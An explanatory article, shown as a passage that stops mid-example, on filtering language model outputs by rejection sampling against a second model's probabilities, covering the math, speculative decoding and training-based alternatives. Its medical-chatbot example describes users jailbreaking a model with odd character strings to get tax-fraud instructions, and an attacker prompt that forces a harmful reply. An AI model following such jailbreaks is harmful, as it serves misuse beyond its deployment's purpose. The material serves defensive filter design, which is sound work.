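# Filtering language model outputs by rejection sampling with a second model's probabilities

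## What is a density-model filter, and how does rejection sampling work?

A density-model filter uses one language model's probabilities to control another's output. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. One model, the generator, writes a complete text, and a second, the density model, computes how probable that text is under its own distribution. The filter compares the two models' probabilities for the text, then either accepts it or discards it and draws another. The filter does not change the generator. The accept-or-reject step comes from rejection sampling, a method from the 1940s for drawing from a distribution that is easy to evaluate but hard to sample directly.

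Suppose a health service wants a chatbot that answers only medical questions. A large general model writes good answers, but a user can also get it to explain how to commit tax fraud, sometimes just by adding a string of odd characters to the request. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) paired such a model, Llama-3-8B, with a far smaller one of 184 million parameters. The small model was trained on about 200,000 medical question-and-answer pairs, and then on Llama's own answers to medical questions. It assigns a fairly high probability to a paragraph about asthma and an extremely low one to a five-point plan for tax fraud. It receives only the proposed answer, not the user's question, so the odd characters can't affect it directly.

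The generator produces text y in reply to prompt x with probability g(y|x), and the density model assigns the same text probability d(y|x). For a fixed prompt, these shorten to g(y) and d(y). A density model that ignores the prompt, like the medical one, has only d(y). The density ratio is d(y)/g(y). The intended target, q, is the distribution the operator wants outputs to follow (all sensible medical answers, say). Nobody has q, so the density model is used as a stand-in, and rejection sampling's guarantees apply to d, not q.

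### The probability of a whole text

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text.

d(y) = d(y₁) × d(y₂ | y₁) × … × d(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, calculate the probability of the sentence "I want English food" using a very simple model built from queries about restaurants in Berkeley. The model assigns a probability of 0.25 to a query starting with "I", 0.33 to "want" coming after "I", 0.0011 to "English" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "English", and 0.68 to the sentence stopping there. The product is 0.000031. Their model uses only the previous word to predict the next, while a modern one uses all the preceding text, but the multiplication is the same. Without the factor for stopping, the probabilities would sum to one separately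 for each length of text, and there would be no single distribution over texts to sample from.

Products like this shrink quickly as the text gets longer. A 400-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.1 has a total probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. In practice, implementations use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The restaurant sentence has a natural log probability of about −10.4 and the 400-token answer one of about −921, both of which a computer can easily represent. The log of the density ratio is then a subtraction, log d(y) − log g(y).

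The generator's probability depends on how one samples from it. *Large Language Models*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives an example with four candidate tokens, the most likely of which has a probability of 0.44. Dividing the model's raw scores by a "temperature" of 0.5 before converting them to probabilities raises that token's probability to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. So g(y) must be the probability under the sampling settings in use. A filter that samples at temperature 0.1 but looks up probabilities at temperature 1 is wrong by a factor of more than two on this token, and such errors multiply from token to token.

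### The algorithm and its proof

Rejection sampling needs one more ingredient, a bounding constant M, large enough that d(y) ≤ M g(y) for every text y. In other words, M is at least as large as the largest density ratio. Then:

1. Draw a text y from the generator.
2. Compute the acceptance probability, d(y)/(M g(y)). The choice of M keeps it between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1. If u is no larger than the acceptance probability, return y.
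4. Otherwise discard y and start again with a fresh draw.

On the log scale the test in step 3 reads log u ≤ log d(y) − log g(y) − log M.

The claim is that the texts this procedure returns follow d exactly, even though every one of them came out of g. For a round to end with the acceptance of some particular y, the generator has to produce y and the filter has to let it through. The probability of both is

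g(y) × d(y)/(M g(y)) = d(y)/M.

The generator's probability cancels, so a round proposes and accepts y with probability d(y)/M. The d(y) sum to 1 over all texts, so a round accepts some text with probability 1/M. The probability that an accepted text is y is therefore (d(y)/M)/(1/M) = d(y), as claimed.

The sum in the middle of that argument is the acceptance rate, A(M), the share of proposals that are accepted. When M is valid, A(M) equals 1/M. Rounds are independent, so the average number of draws per returned text is 1/A(M), which in this case is M.

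M must be at least 1 because each model's probabilities sum to 1, and it can equal 1 only if the two models agree on every text. The more they disagree at the worst point, the larger M has to be. The statistics textbook section *Rejection Sampling* gives two numerical examples. Sampling from a bell curve using draws from a similar curve with heavier tails requires M = 1.257, and about 80% of draws are accepted. Sampling uniform numbers between 0 and 1 using draws from an exponential distribution requires M = 2.718, and only about 37% are accepted. A larger M than necessary still gives exactly d but rejects more draws. If M is too small, step 2 fails because some acceptance probabilities would exceed 1.

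Rejection sampling also requires that the generator be able to produce every text that d allows. If it can never produce one of them, the ratio for that text is infinite and no M is large enough. This can easily happen by accident with language models, because common sampling settings discard all but the most likely tokens at each step, which gives many ordinary texts a g of exactly zero.

### Four outputs

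For example, a generator might have only four possible replies to a prompt, the fourth of which is harmful (such as a dangerous dose). The generator produces the harmful reply 5% of the time, while the density model assigns it a probability of 0.1%.

| Output | g | d | d/g | Acceptance probability | Expected acceptances in 20,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 6,000 |
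| 2 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 1.333 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.199 | 1.327 | 0.995 | 2,985 |
| 4 (harmful) | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 15 |

Output 2 has the largest ratio, so the smallest valid M is 4/3. Dividing each ratio by 4/3 gives the acceptance probabilities. The filter accepts 15,000 of 20,000 draws on average, an acceptance rate of 0.75, and the accepted texts split 40%, 40%, 19.9% and 0.1%, matching their probabilities under d. Returning a text takes 1.33 draws on average, and the chance of five rejections in a row is about one in a thousand.

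The filter can only discard the generator's outputs. To match the proportions in d, it keeps every draw of output 2, which the generator underproduces most relative to d, and rejects some draws of every other output. It therefore rejects two fifths of the draws of output 1, even though output 1 is harmless. The harmful reply's frequency falls to one in a thousand, the probability d assigns it, and sampling exactly from d cannot lower it further.

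The same procedure works if the density model supplies only relative scores. Suppose it scores the four outputs 400, 400, 199 and 1, and the operator doesn't know that these sum to 1,000. The largest ratio of score to g is 400/0.30, or about 1,333. Using that as the constant gives the same four acceptance probabilities as before, because the factor of 1,000 is in both the score and the constant and cancels. In general, if d(y) = P(y)/Z for some score P with an unknown total Z, any constant B with P(y) ≤ B g(y) for every y works, and the corresponding M is B/Z. The operator can't compute the acceptance rate beforehand without Z, but can estimate it from the fraction of samples accepted.

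### Two ways to measure a gap between distributions

Exact rejection sampling produces accepted texts that follow the distribution d. If any part of the process is approximate, we need to measure how far the result is from d. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) uses two standard measures.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each output. For g and d in the table, that is ½ (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.049 + 0.049) = 0.149. The largest difference occurs for the event "output 2 or output 3", which has probability 0.599 under d and 0.45 under g.

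KL divergence is the average log ratio of two distributions, taken under the first:

KL(p‖r) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/r(y)).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and has no upper limit. Its value depends on the order in which they are compared. In the example, KL(d‖g) is 0.078 and KL(g‖d) is 0.178, mostly because of the harmful reply, which appears 5% of the time under g and contributes the log of 50 each time. A rare text whose probability differs by a factor of fifty has little effect on total variation, but it can have a large effect on KL divergence if the average is taken under the distribution that makes the text more likely.

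### Where the method comes from, and the other thing people call by its name

Eckhardt (1987), in *The Monte Carlo Method*, traces rejection sampling to a letter that the mathematician John von Neumann wrote to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam in 1947. To simulate neutrons on early computers, they needed to turn uniform random numbers into numbers with some other distribution, such as that of the distances neutrons travel before a collision. Von Neumann's method can be pictured as drawing the curve of the desired distribution inside a box, scattering points evenly over the box, and keeping the horizontal position of each point that lands under the curve. More points land under the curve where it is higher, so the kept positions follow the desired distribution.

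The published version, von Neumann's *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951), scales the curve by a factor a to keep it below 1. With a uniform generator, a is 1/M in the notation used here. Devroye's *Nonuniform Random Variate Generation* (2006) states the method for an arbitrary generator and adds that it also works for discrete outcomes, such as texts.

In papers on training language models, "rejection sampling" usually means something else. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a book on training with human feedback, describes the procedure. One generates several replies to each of many prompts, scores them all with a reward model (a model that rates the quality of a text), and then fine-tunes the original model on the replies with the highest scores. WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat both used it. Lambert traces the name to the statistical method, but there isn't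 much left of the original. The score need not be a probability, the generator's own probability plays no part, there is no M, and the procedure ends by changing the model's weights. (Leave out the fine-tuning and simply return the top reply, and the result is best-of-n selection.)

Whether a reply is kept also depends on the other replies. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four replies each. Keeping the best reply to each prompt gives five training examples. Keeping the five best replies overall gives two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. In von Neumann's method, by contrast, a text's chance of acceptance depends only on that text and M.

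Rejection sampling in the older sense is still used for language models. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that samples up to N texts and accepts each with probability min(1, d(y)/(M g(y))), where the minimum caps the probability at 1 when d(y)/g(y) exceeds M. If it rejects all N, it returns one more draw from the generator, unfiltered. When the medical chatbot runs out of tries, it instead returns no answer, which is called abstention. This difference matters a lot for a safety filter because the unfiltered fallback lets through whatever the generator writes.

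### Why not sample from the density model directly?

Exact rejection sampling produces texts that follow d. If d is a language model that one can sample from, sampling it directly, token by token, produces texts with the same distribution and takes less computation, because no texts are thrown away.

Rejection sampling is useful when d can score texts but can't be sampled from directly. Eikema and colleagues wanted texts from the small language model GPT-2 that contain the word "Wikileaks", with their relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. A finished text's score is its probability under GPT-2 if it contains the word, and zero if it doesn't. Sampling from that distribution one token at a time is hard, because the right probability for the next token depends on how likely the word is to appear across all possible continuations. With GPT-2 itself as the generator, the ratio of the score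 to g is always 1 or 0, so the constant can be 1, and rejection sampling means discarding every text without the word. This method samples exactly from the desired distribution, but it is slow if the word is rare.

d may also be poor at generating text. Emde and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a model must produce a string of numbers, an instruction, and then the same numbers in sorted order. A small model trained only on sorting integers produced valid strings 60 to 67% of the time, compared with 91 to 93% for a larger model that had also learned other tasks. Both are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about chatbots from the exact figures. But the medical density model is even less suited to generating responses than the small sorter, because it is trained on answers without their questions. A direct sample from it would be medical prose on a subject the user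 hadn't raised.

Exact rejection sampling would not help there, because it would reproduce the same irrelevant prose. The chatbot's operator wants to keep the large model's answers except those that are much less probable under the medical model than under the generator. Using the density model only as a limit on the generator in this way requires setting M below the exact bound.

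## What does the constant M control?

With M below the largest density ratio, the filter simply accepts every text whose acceptance probability would otherwise exceed 1, so the rule becomes

acceptance probability = min(1, d(y)/(M g(y))).

M can now be any positive number. A large M makes the output follow the density model, and a very small one leaves the generator's output unchanged. In between, the filter mostly keeps the generator's distribution but makes texts less frequent if the generator produces them far more often than the density model would. M also determines how many draws the filter rejects.

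### The output distribution

The probability that a round proposes and accepts y is now

g(y) × min(1, d(y)/(M g(y))) = min(g(y), d(y)/M).

Adding this up over all texts gives the acceptance rate, A(M) = Σ min(g(y), d(y)/M). Dividing by A(M) gives the distribution of the texts the filter returns if it keeps drawing until it accepts one:

P(output = y) = min(g(y), d(y)/M) / A(M).

Eikema and colleagues prove this formula for their method, quasi-rejection sampling, and trace it to a 1998 paper by Liu, Chen and Wong on reducing the computation that simulations need. The formula is easier to read in terms of the cap, c = 1/M, because the numerator is then min(g(y), c d(y)). The filter keeps the generator's probability up to c times d(y) and removes anything above that. Dividing by A(M) makes the remaining probabilities sum to 1.

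If M is at or above the largest density ratio, the numerator is always d(y)/M and the output is exactly d, as in ordinary rejection sampling. If M is at or below the smallest density ratio, the numerator is always g(y), the filter accepts everything, and the output is exactly g. (A text with d(y) = 0 is an exception, because the filter rejects it however small M is.)

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this whole range in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a model they trust to be safe and move towards a newer one, trained to perform better, by raising c, which they calibrate on data from the safe model. When c is small, the filter would reject most draws from the newer model, so they draw from the safe model instead and accept with probability min(1, g(y)/(c d(y))). This gives the same output distribution, with an acceptance rate of M × A(M) instead of A(M).

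### Changing M in the four-output example

The table below shows how M affects the four-output example. The filter's output distribution matches the density model's at M = 4/3 and the generator's at M = 0.02. The last column gives the total variation distance between the filter's output distribution and d.

| M | c | A(M) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Harmful output | Distance from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
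| 2 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 4/3 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.851 | 0.470 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 0.0012 | 0.070 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.951 | 0.526 | 0.315 | 0.158 | 0.0013 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.960 | 0.521 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.0104 | 0.130 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.0500 | 0.149 |

Raising M above 4/3, the largest density ratio, only adds computation. At M = 2, the filter makes 2 draws per output on average instead of 1.33.

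Lowering M from 4/3 at first mainly reduces the number of harmless draws the filter rejects. The filter rejects two fifths of the draws of output 1 when M is 4/3, one fifth when M is 1, and none when M is 0.8. Below 0.8, it rejects only draws of the harmful output. Lowering M further prevents almost no rejections, but the harmful output's probability rises nearly in proportion to 1/M, reaching 0.0104 at M = 0.1 and its unfiltered value of 0.05 at M = 0.02.

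M = 0.8 looks like the best value in the table for a chatbot operator who wants the generator's answers without the harmful one. The three harmless outputs keep the generator's proportions of 50 to 30 to 15, the filter rejects fewer than one draw in twenty, and the harmful output is about 38 times rarer than without a filter. The distance from d is 0.126, not much lower than the unfiltered generator's 0.149, but nearly all of it comes from the proportions of the harmless outputs, and this operator prefers the generator's proportions to those of d.

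### M = 1 and speculative decoding

At M = 1, the acceptance rate is the sum of min(g(y), d(y)), which is the overlap between the two distributions. It equals 1 minus their total variation distance. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, give a short proof. For every text,

|g(y) − d(y)| = g(y) + d(y) − 2 min(g(y), d(y)).

Summing over all texts gives twice the total variation distance between g and d on the left and 2 − 2A(1) on the right, so the distance is 1 − A(1). In the example, the distance is 0.149 and the acceptance rate is 0.851. Since A(M) never increases with M, A(1) is the highest acceptance rate a filter can have with M above 1 and the lowest it can have with M below 1.

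Speculative decoding, a method for making language models faster, applies the same rule to single tokens. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them all in one pass, accepting each with probability min(1, d/g), where d is now the large model's probability for the token and g the small model's. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) gives the acceptance rate for a drafted token as 1 minus the total variation distance between the models. *DIVERSED* (2026) proves that the accepted tokens alone follow the minimum of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to 1, which is the formula above with M = 1. To make its overall output follow the large model's distribution, speculative decoding replaces a rejected token with a draw from a distribution proportional to max(0, d − g). A density-model filter instead draws again from the generator, so its output stays partway between g and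 d.

Some versions of speculative decoding accept more tokens by giving up exactness. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) analyses one that accepts with probability min(1, d/(ℓg)) for a "lenience" ℓ between 0 and 1, so ℓ is M for a single token. This caps each token's probability at d/ℓ and changes how the method makes up for tokens that the small model underproduces. The paper tests these two effects separately on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With the cap alone, the models solved 75 to 76% of the problems at every setting, about as many as with exact speculative decoding. With only the other change, they solved 50 to 66%, although the large model accepted more tokens per step. This suggests that most of the damage comes from tokens the small model heavily overproduces, which the cap restrains. The evidence is indirect for a filter on whole texts, which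 has no replacement distribution.

### Two ceilings on the output

The numerator min(g(y), d(y)/M) is no larger than either of its two terms, which puts two upper limits on the output:

- the generator ceiling, P(output = y) ≤ g(y)/A(M)
- the density ceiling, P(output = y) ≤ d(y)/(M A(M))

The filter makes no text more than 1/A(M) times as probable as it is under the generator, or more than 1/(M A(M)) times as probable as it is under the density model. Under the smooth rule, every text's probability equals the lower of these two limits. Both limits also hold for any set of texts, because the probabilities of its members add up. If the density model gives all harmful replies together a probability of 0.001, then at M = 0.1 and an acceptance rate of 0.96 the filter returns a harmful reply with probability at most 0.001/(0.1 × 0.96), or about 0.0104, however many harmful replies there are.

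The generator ceiling sets a minimum average number of draws per output for any given change to the output distribution. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, prove that the ceiling holds for every possible acceptance rule. Making one text 100 times as probable as it is under the generator therefore takes at least 100 draws per output on average. For the same reason, no acceptance rule can sample exactly from d with fewer draws on average than ordinary rejection sampling with the smallest valid M. The paper also proves the converse, that if a distribution gives no text more than K times its probability under the generator, some acceptance rule produces that distribution with an acceptance rate of at least 1/K.

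The density ceiling is the one that matters for safety, because it uses a model the operator trusts to limit the output. It depends on the product M × A(M), which equals 1 when sampling is exact and falls as M decreases. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) show in *Uniform Race* that the same product bounds the filter's error. Since M × min(g(y), d(y)/M) never exceeds d(y), d is a mixture of the filter's output distribution, with weight M × A(M), and some other distribution. The total variation distance between the output distribution and d is therefore at most 1 − M × A(M). This bound never rises as M increases, but it can be very loose when M is small. In the example, the bound is 0.149 at M = 1, where the true distance is 0.070, and 0.904 at M = 0.1, where the true distance is 0.130. Vyas and colleagues prove the corresponding bound on the distance from the generator, 1 − A(M).

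### Limiting the number of tries

The density ceiling has A(M) in the denominator, and A(M) depends on the prompt. Suppose a user finds a prompt that makes the generator give the harmful reply every time. The reply's probability under g is then 1, while a density model that ignores the prompt still assigns it 0.001. At M = 0.1, the filter accepts each draw with probability 0.01. If it keeps drawing until it accepts something, it will always return the harmful reply, after about 100 draws on average. The density ceiling still holds, but it is 0.001/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1, so it doesn't limit the probability of the harmful reply.

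The remedy is to stop after T tries and abstain. To return y on try number t, the filter has to reject t − 1 draws and then draw and accept y. The probability of this is

(1 − A(M))^(t−1) × min(g(y), d(y)/M),

which is at most d(y)/M. Adding up the T tries gives

P(the filter returns y within T tries) ≤ T d(y)/M.

The limit no longer contains A(M), so it doesn't depend on how the generator responds to the prompt. With five tries, the attacker in the example gets the harmful reply with probability at most 5 × 0.001/0.1 = 0.05. The exact probability is 0.049, and the filter otherwise abstains.

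Ordinary users lose very little from this. The chance of abstaining is (1 − A(M))^T. With the original prompt and M = 0.1, that is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. Raising T makes abstention even rarer but proportionally raises the limit on harmful replies.

Emde and colleagues use this bound to certify their medical chatbot, with a cap that grows with the length of the answer. However, their rule for accepting a text is deterministic.

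### Smooth and hard acceptance

The smooth rule accepts a text with probability min(1, d(y)/(M g(y))), so a text slightly over the cap loses only a little of its probability. The hard rule accepts a text only if g(y)/d(y) is at most c. Vyas and colleagues give both rules and point out that the hard one is discontinuous, so a tiny change in a text's probability can take it from certain acceptance to certain rejection.

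In the four-output example, g/d is 1.25, 0.75 and about 0.75 for the three harmless outputs and 50 for the harmful one. With c = 10, the hard rule accepts every draw of the harmless outputs and rejects every draw of the harmful one, so its acceptance rate is 0.95. The smooth rule with the same c returns the harmful output about 1% of the time.

Both ceilings and the T-try limit also apply to the hard rule, because the mass it accepts is either g(y) or 0 and never exceeds min(g(y), c d(y)). Emde and colleagues note that a smooth rule would give their chatbot the same bound, so the bounds give no reason to prefer either rule. The rules differ on overproduced texts, which the smooth rule accepts up to the density ceiling and the hard rule always rejects.

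A small c does much more harm under the hard rule than under the smooth rule. With c = 1, the hard rule rejects output 1, the generator's most common harmless reply, and accepts only 45% of draws. With c = 0.75, which is M = 4/3, it returns output 2 every time, whereas the smooth rule samples exactly from d. So the hard rule needs a cap well above the ratios of ordinary good texts. Vyas and colleagues prove that if δ is the total variation distance between g and d, the smooth rule accepts at least 1 − δ of draws for any c of 1 or more. Their guarantee for the hard rule requires a larger c, at least 2/(1 − δ), and the guaranteed acceptance rate is only (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). In the example, δ is 0.149, so the guaranteed rates are 85% for the smooth rule and 74% for the hard rule once c is at least 2.35.

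Two theorems seem to favour the smooth rule. Verine and colleagues prove that, among all rules with a given minimum acceptance rate, the smooth rule brings the output closest to d under every f-divergence, a family of measures that includes total variation and KL divergence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Jackpot*, use a version of this result for KL divergence to train a large model on text written by a smaller one, filtering it token by token. Exact rejection sampling would be impractical there because the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, and a single rare token with an extreme ratio would force M up until the filter rejected nearly everything. In their simulations, a much smaller M kept over 90% of tokens and sometimes cut the KL divergence by a factor of ten.

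These theorems matter if the aim is to imitate d, as it is in training, but they are a poor guide for a safety filter. At an acceptance rate of 0.95 in the four-output example, the output's total variation distance from d is almost the same under both rules (0.125 for the smooth rule and 0.126 for the hard rule). The KL divergence from d to the output is small for the smooth rule and infinite for the hard one. It is infinite only because the hard rule never returns the harmful reply, which d occasionally would, and an operator would count that as a success.

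The case for the smooth rule is stronger when the density model assigns too little probability to good texts. Suppose a correct answer about a rare disease is 100 times as probable under the generator as under the density model, whose training data barely covered the disease. With c = 10, the hard rule never returns this answer, while the smooth rule accepts it one time in ten. If all of the generator's good answers have this ratio, the hard filter always abstains, and a smooth filter with five tries answers 41% of the time. But the smooth rule also accepts a harmful text with a ratio of 100 one time in ten, because it depends only on the ratio.

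Emde and colleagues used PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, to measure how many good answers a hard rule can reject. They counted a question as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the filter also accepted the written-out correct answer. Without a filter, the score was 73.4%. It fell to 66.7% when they set the cap low enough to guarantee that no off-topic answer in their test set could have a probability above 10⁻⁵, whatever the prompt. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, it was 47.7%. All of the loss came from correct answers that the filter rejected. Raising c would let some of them through, but it would also raise the limit on off-topic answers in proportion.

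### The same constant in other papers

Papers on this rule use different symbols for M and c. The two uses of β are especially easy to confuse because raising it moves the output towards d in quasi-rejection sampling but towards g in conformal policy control. In the table, Z is the total of an unnormalised score and N is the length of the text in tokens.

| Source | Parameter | M | c |
|---|---|---|---|
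| Eikema and colleagues | β | β/Z (β if the scores sum to 1) | Z/β |
| Vyas and colleagues, with one safe model | k | 2^(−k) | 2^k |
| Emde and colleagues | k | 2^(−kN) | 2^(kN) |
| Prinster and colleagues | β | 1/β | β |
| Chen and colleagues, per token | λ | λ | 1/λ |
| *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, per token | ℓ | ℓ | 1/ℓ |

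## Why does the cost grow so quickly with the length of the text?

Exact rejection sampling takes M draws per returned text on average, and M must be at least as large as the largest density ratio of any text. In the four-output example, M was only 4/3. A real text's ratio is the product of the ratios for each of its tokens, so M can be extremely large even when the two models nearly agree on every token.

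### Small gaps add up

A text's probability is a product over its tokens, so the log of the density ratio is a sum:

log d(y)/g(y) = Σ log [ d(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / g(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ].

The average of this sum over texts drawn from d is KL(d‖g). A maximum can't be smaller than an average, so the largest log ratio is at least KL(d‖g), and every valid M satisfies

M ≥ e^KL(d‖g).

KL divergence adds up over tokens and is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the models diverge by an average of 0.05 nats per token, they diverge by 10 nats over a 200-token text, and exact sampling takes at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, draws per accepted text on average. Doubling the length squares this minimum, so a 400-token text takes at least 485 million draws.

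Suppose that at every position there are two equally good words, and that the density model picks each half the time while the generator picks them 65% and 35% of the time. Few readers would notice this difference, which is a gap of 0.047 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, it puts the lower limit on M at about 12,500. The smallest valid M is far larger, because M must be at least as large as the ratio of the density model's probability to the generator's for every possible text. For the text in which the generator's less favoured word comes up every time, that ratio is (0.5/0.35)²⁰⁰, or about 10³¹.

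The lower limit is exact when every text that d allows has the same ratio. This happens when d is the generator's distribution restricted to texts that pass a yes-or-no test, such as containing the word "Wikileaks". If a share Z of the generator's texts pass, each of them has a ratio of 1/Z. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that the KL divergence is then −log Z, so the expected number of draws, 1/Z, grows exponentially with the divergence.

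Giving up exactness raises the acceptance rate, but the rate still falls as texts get longer. With M = 1 in the two-word example, the filter accepts 85% of one-token texts, about 3% of 200-token texts and fewer than two in a million 1,000-token texts. To keep the acceptance rate steady, M has to shrink as texts get longer. The medical chatbot's cap has this effect because it grows with the length of the answer, which makes the limit looser for long texts.

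Verine and colleagues proved that no acceptance rule for whole texts can sample exactly with fewer draws. The remaining options are to change the generator, intervene before the text is finished, or settle for a different output distribution.

### A better generator

The number of draws needed grows exponentially with KL(d‖g), so a modest improvement in the generator makes it much smaller. Halving the divergence from 0.05 to 0.025 nats per token lowers the minimum for a 200-token text from 22,000 draws to 148. The operator can also bring the density model closer to the generator, as Emde and colleagues did by training theirs on Llama's own medical answers.

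*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that training cannot, in general, close the gap completely, so it cannot always replace the filter. The target is the distribution of a base model's texts that pass some test. In the proof, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and the test checks the solution, so the target contains only puzzles with correct solutions. An ordinary language model with exactly this distribution would give a puzzle positive probability if it had a solution and zero probability otherwise. Computing that probability is fast, so the model would give a fast way to tell which puzzles are solvable. For the puzzles used in the proof, this would contradict P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them.

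The theorem shows only that some targets cannot be reached, and testing for a single word is much easier than solving a hard puzzle. A more ordinary obstacle, which applies to nearly every fine-tuned model, is that fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so a forbidden text stays possible.

Kim and colleagues therefore combine training with rejection in a method called GUARD. They train a generator to approximate the target, then draw from it until a text passes the test. GUARD doesn't compute a density ratio, so it accepts every passing text, and its output keeps the trained generator's proportions among them. If A is the share of texts that pass, a passing text has probability g(y)/A in the output. The log ratio of target to generator is then the log ratio of target to output, minus log A. Averaging over the target gives their second theorem:

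KL(d‖g) = KL(d‖output) − log A.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a small KL(d‖g) guarantees that the sampler is both fast and accurate. If it is 1 nat, at least 37% of draws pass and the output is at most 1 nat from the target. GUARD also never needs more draws on average than the minimum for exact sampling from the same generator, because it leaves some of the gap between the generator and the target uncorrected.

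Kim and colleagues tested how far training could raise the pass rate, using 30-token texts from the small model Gemma-2B that had to contain the word "amazing". Only one in 435 of the base model's texts (0.23%) did. Fine-tuning on the passing texts worked poorly because there were so few of them. Distributional policy gradient worked better because it draws its training texts from the model as it improves, so more of them pass as training goes on. Starting from a model prompted to use the word and training on 800,000 draws raised the pass rate to 41.6%. Each passing text then took an average of 2.4 draws instead of 435, so after about 1,850 texts, the training had saved as many draws as it used.

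In a second experiment, GPT-2 had to write a very happy last sentence for a story with a gloomy opening. The pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

Prompting alone also raised the pass rate, but it badly distorted the output in ways the pass rate doesn't measure. The prompted model put "amazing" near the start of most texts, whereas in the target the word could appear almost anywhere. Its texts were also more alike, scoring 0.193 on a measure of shared four-word phrases, compared with 0.057 for the target and 0.067 for the trained generator.

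Both experiments used small models and short texts, and started with pass rates of one in a few hundred. If only one text in a billion passed, a generator would produce almost no passing texts to learn from, unless a prompt supplied them.

### Accepting or rejecting each token

Speculative decoding avoids the exponential growth in computation by applying the M = 1 rule to each token rather than to the whole text. It replaces each rejected token with a draw from the leftover distribution, which is max(0, d − g) rescaled to sum to 1. Here d and g are the two models' probabilities for the next token given the text so far.

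The result follows d exactly. The probability that a token is drafted and accepted is min(g, d). The probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of these, and this equals the sum of max(0, d − g), because both distributions sum to 1. A replacement therefore adds exactly max(0, d − g) to a token's probability, and

min(g, d) + max(0, d − g) = d.

Suppose the four outputs in the earlier example are four possible next tokens. The accepted drafts have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.001. The remaining 0.149 goes to the two tokens that the generator produces too rarely, with 0.1 going to the second and 0.049 to the third. All four tokens then have their probabilities under d.

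A rejection now discards one token instead of a whole text. In the two-word example, the method rejects 15% of tokens, or about 30 in a 200-token text. Exact rejection sampling of whole texts would take about 10³¹ drafts.

The same multiplication still limits how many tokens are worth drafting at once. If each token has a 90% chance of acceptance, a run of three drafted tokens yields 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.4, accepted tokens on average. But the chance that 200 in a row are accepted is below one in a billion. Speculative decoding therefore drafts a few tokens, keeps those before the first rejection, and starts again from there.

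*On the SPOT* (Shlomi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes speculative decoding as the standard way to speed up ordinary language models without changing their output. Recent work has mostly tried to raise the acceptance rate. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen models, which draft tokens with small prediction modules attached to the main model. Developers usually train such modules to minimise KL divergence, but the acceptance rate is 1 minus the total variation distance, so Li and colleagues trained them to minimise that distance directly. With three drafted tokens, acceptance rose from 75.1% to 83.1% on software engineering tasks and from 90.3% to 97.0% on other agent tasks. The new training raised generation speed by up to 25%. Compared with no speculative decoding, the whole method made reinforcement learning, which requires the model to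 write huge numbers of texts, up to 1.8 times faster.

Shlomi and colleagues extend exact checking to diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in an order determined during generation. The drafter has to predict both which blank comes next and what goes in it. The method runs at up to 3.4 times the usual speed.

Speculative decoding is also exact and avoids the exponential growth in computation, but it needs d's probability for every possible next token at every position. A language model can provide these probabilities, but if d is one, the output is exactly what d would have written on its own. The medical chatbot would then produce the small model's prose, which its operator doesn't want.

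If d can score only finished texts, as with the "Wikileaks" target, its next-token probabilities aren't available. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) explains that computing them would mean adding up the target's probabilities for every possible ending.

### Rejecting tokens and keeping a correcting weight

Programs that must produce valid code or database queries usually block each token that would make the text invalid and pick among the rest in proportion to the generator's probabilities. Every finished text is valid, but the distribution over whole texts is wrong.

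Suppose a text can begin with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and the generator then produces a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 99% of the time after B. Only 1% of the generator's valid texts begin with A. A token-level test allows both openings, since each has some valid continuation, and then forces a valid one. Half of the texts now begin with A, fifty times too many, and all of those texts have endings that were very unlikely under the generator.

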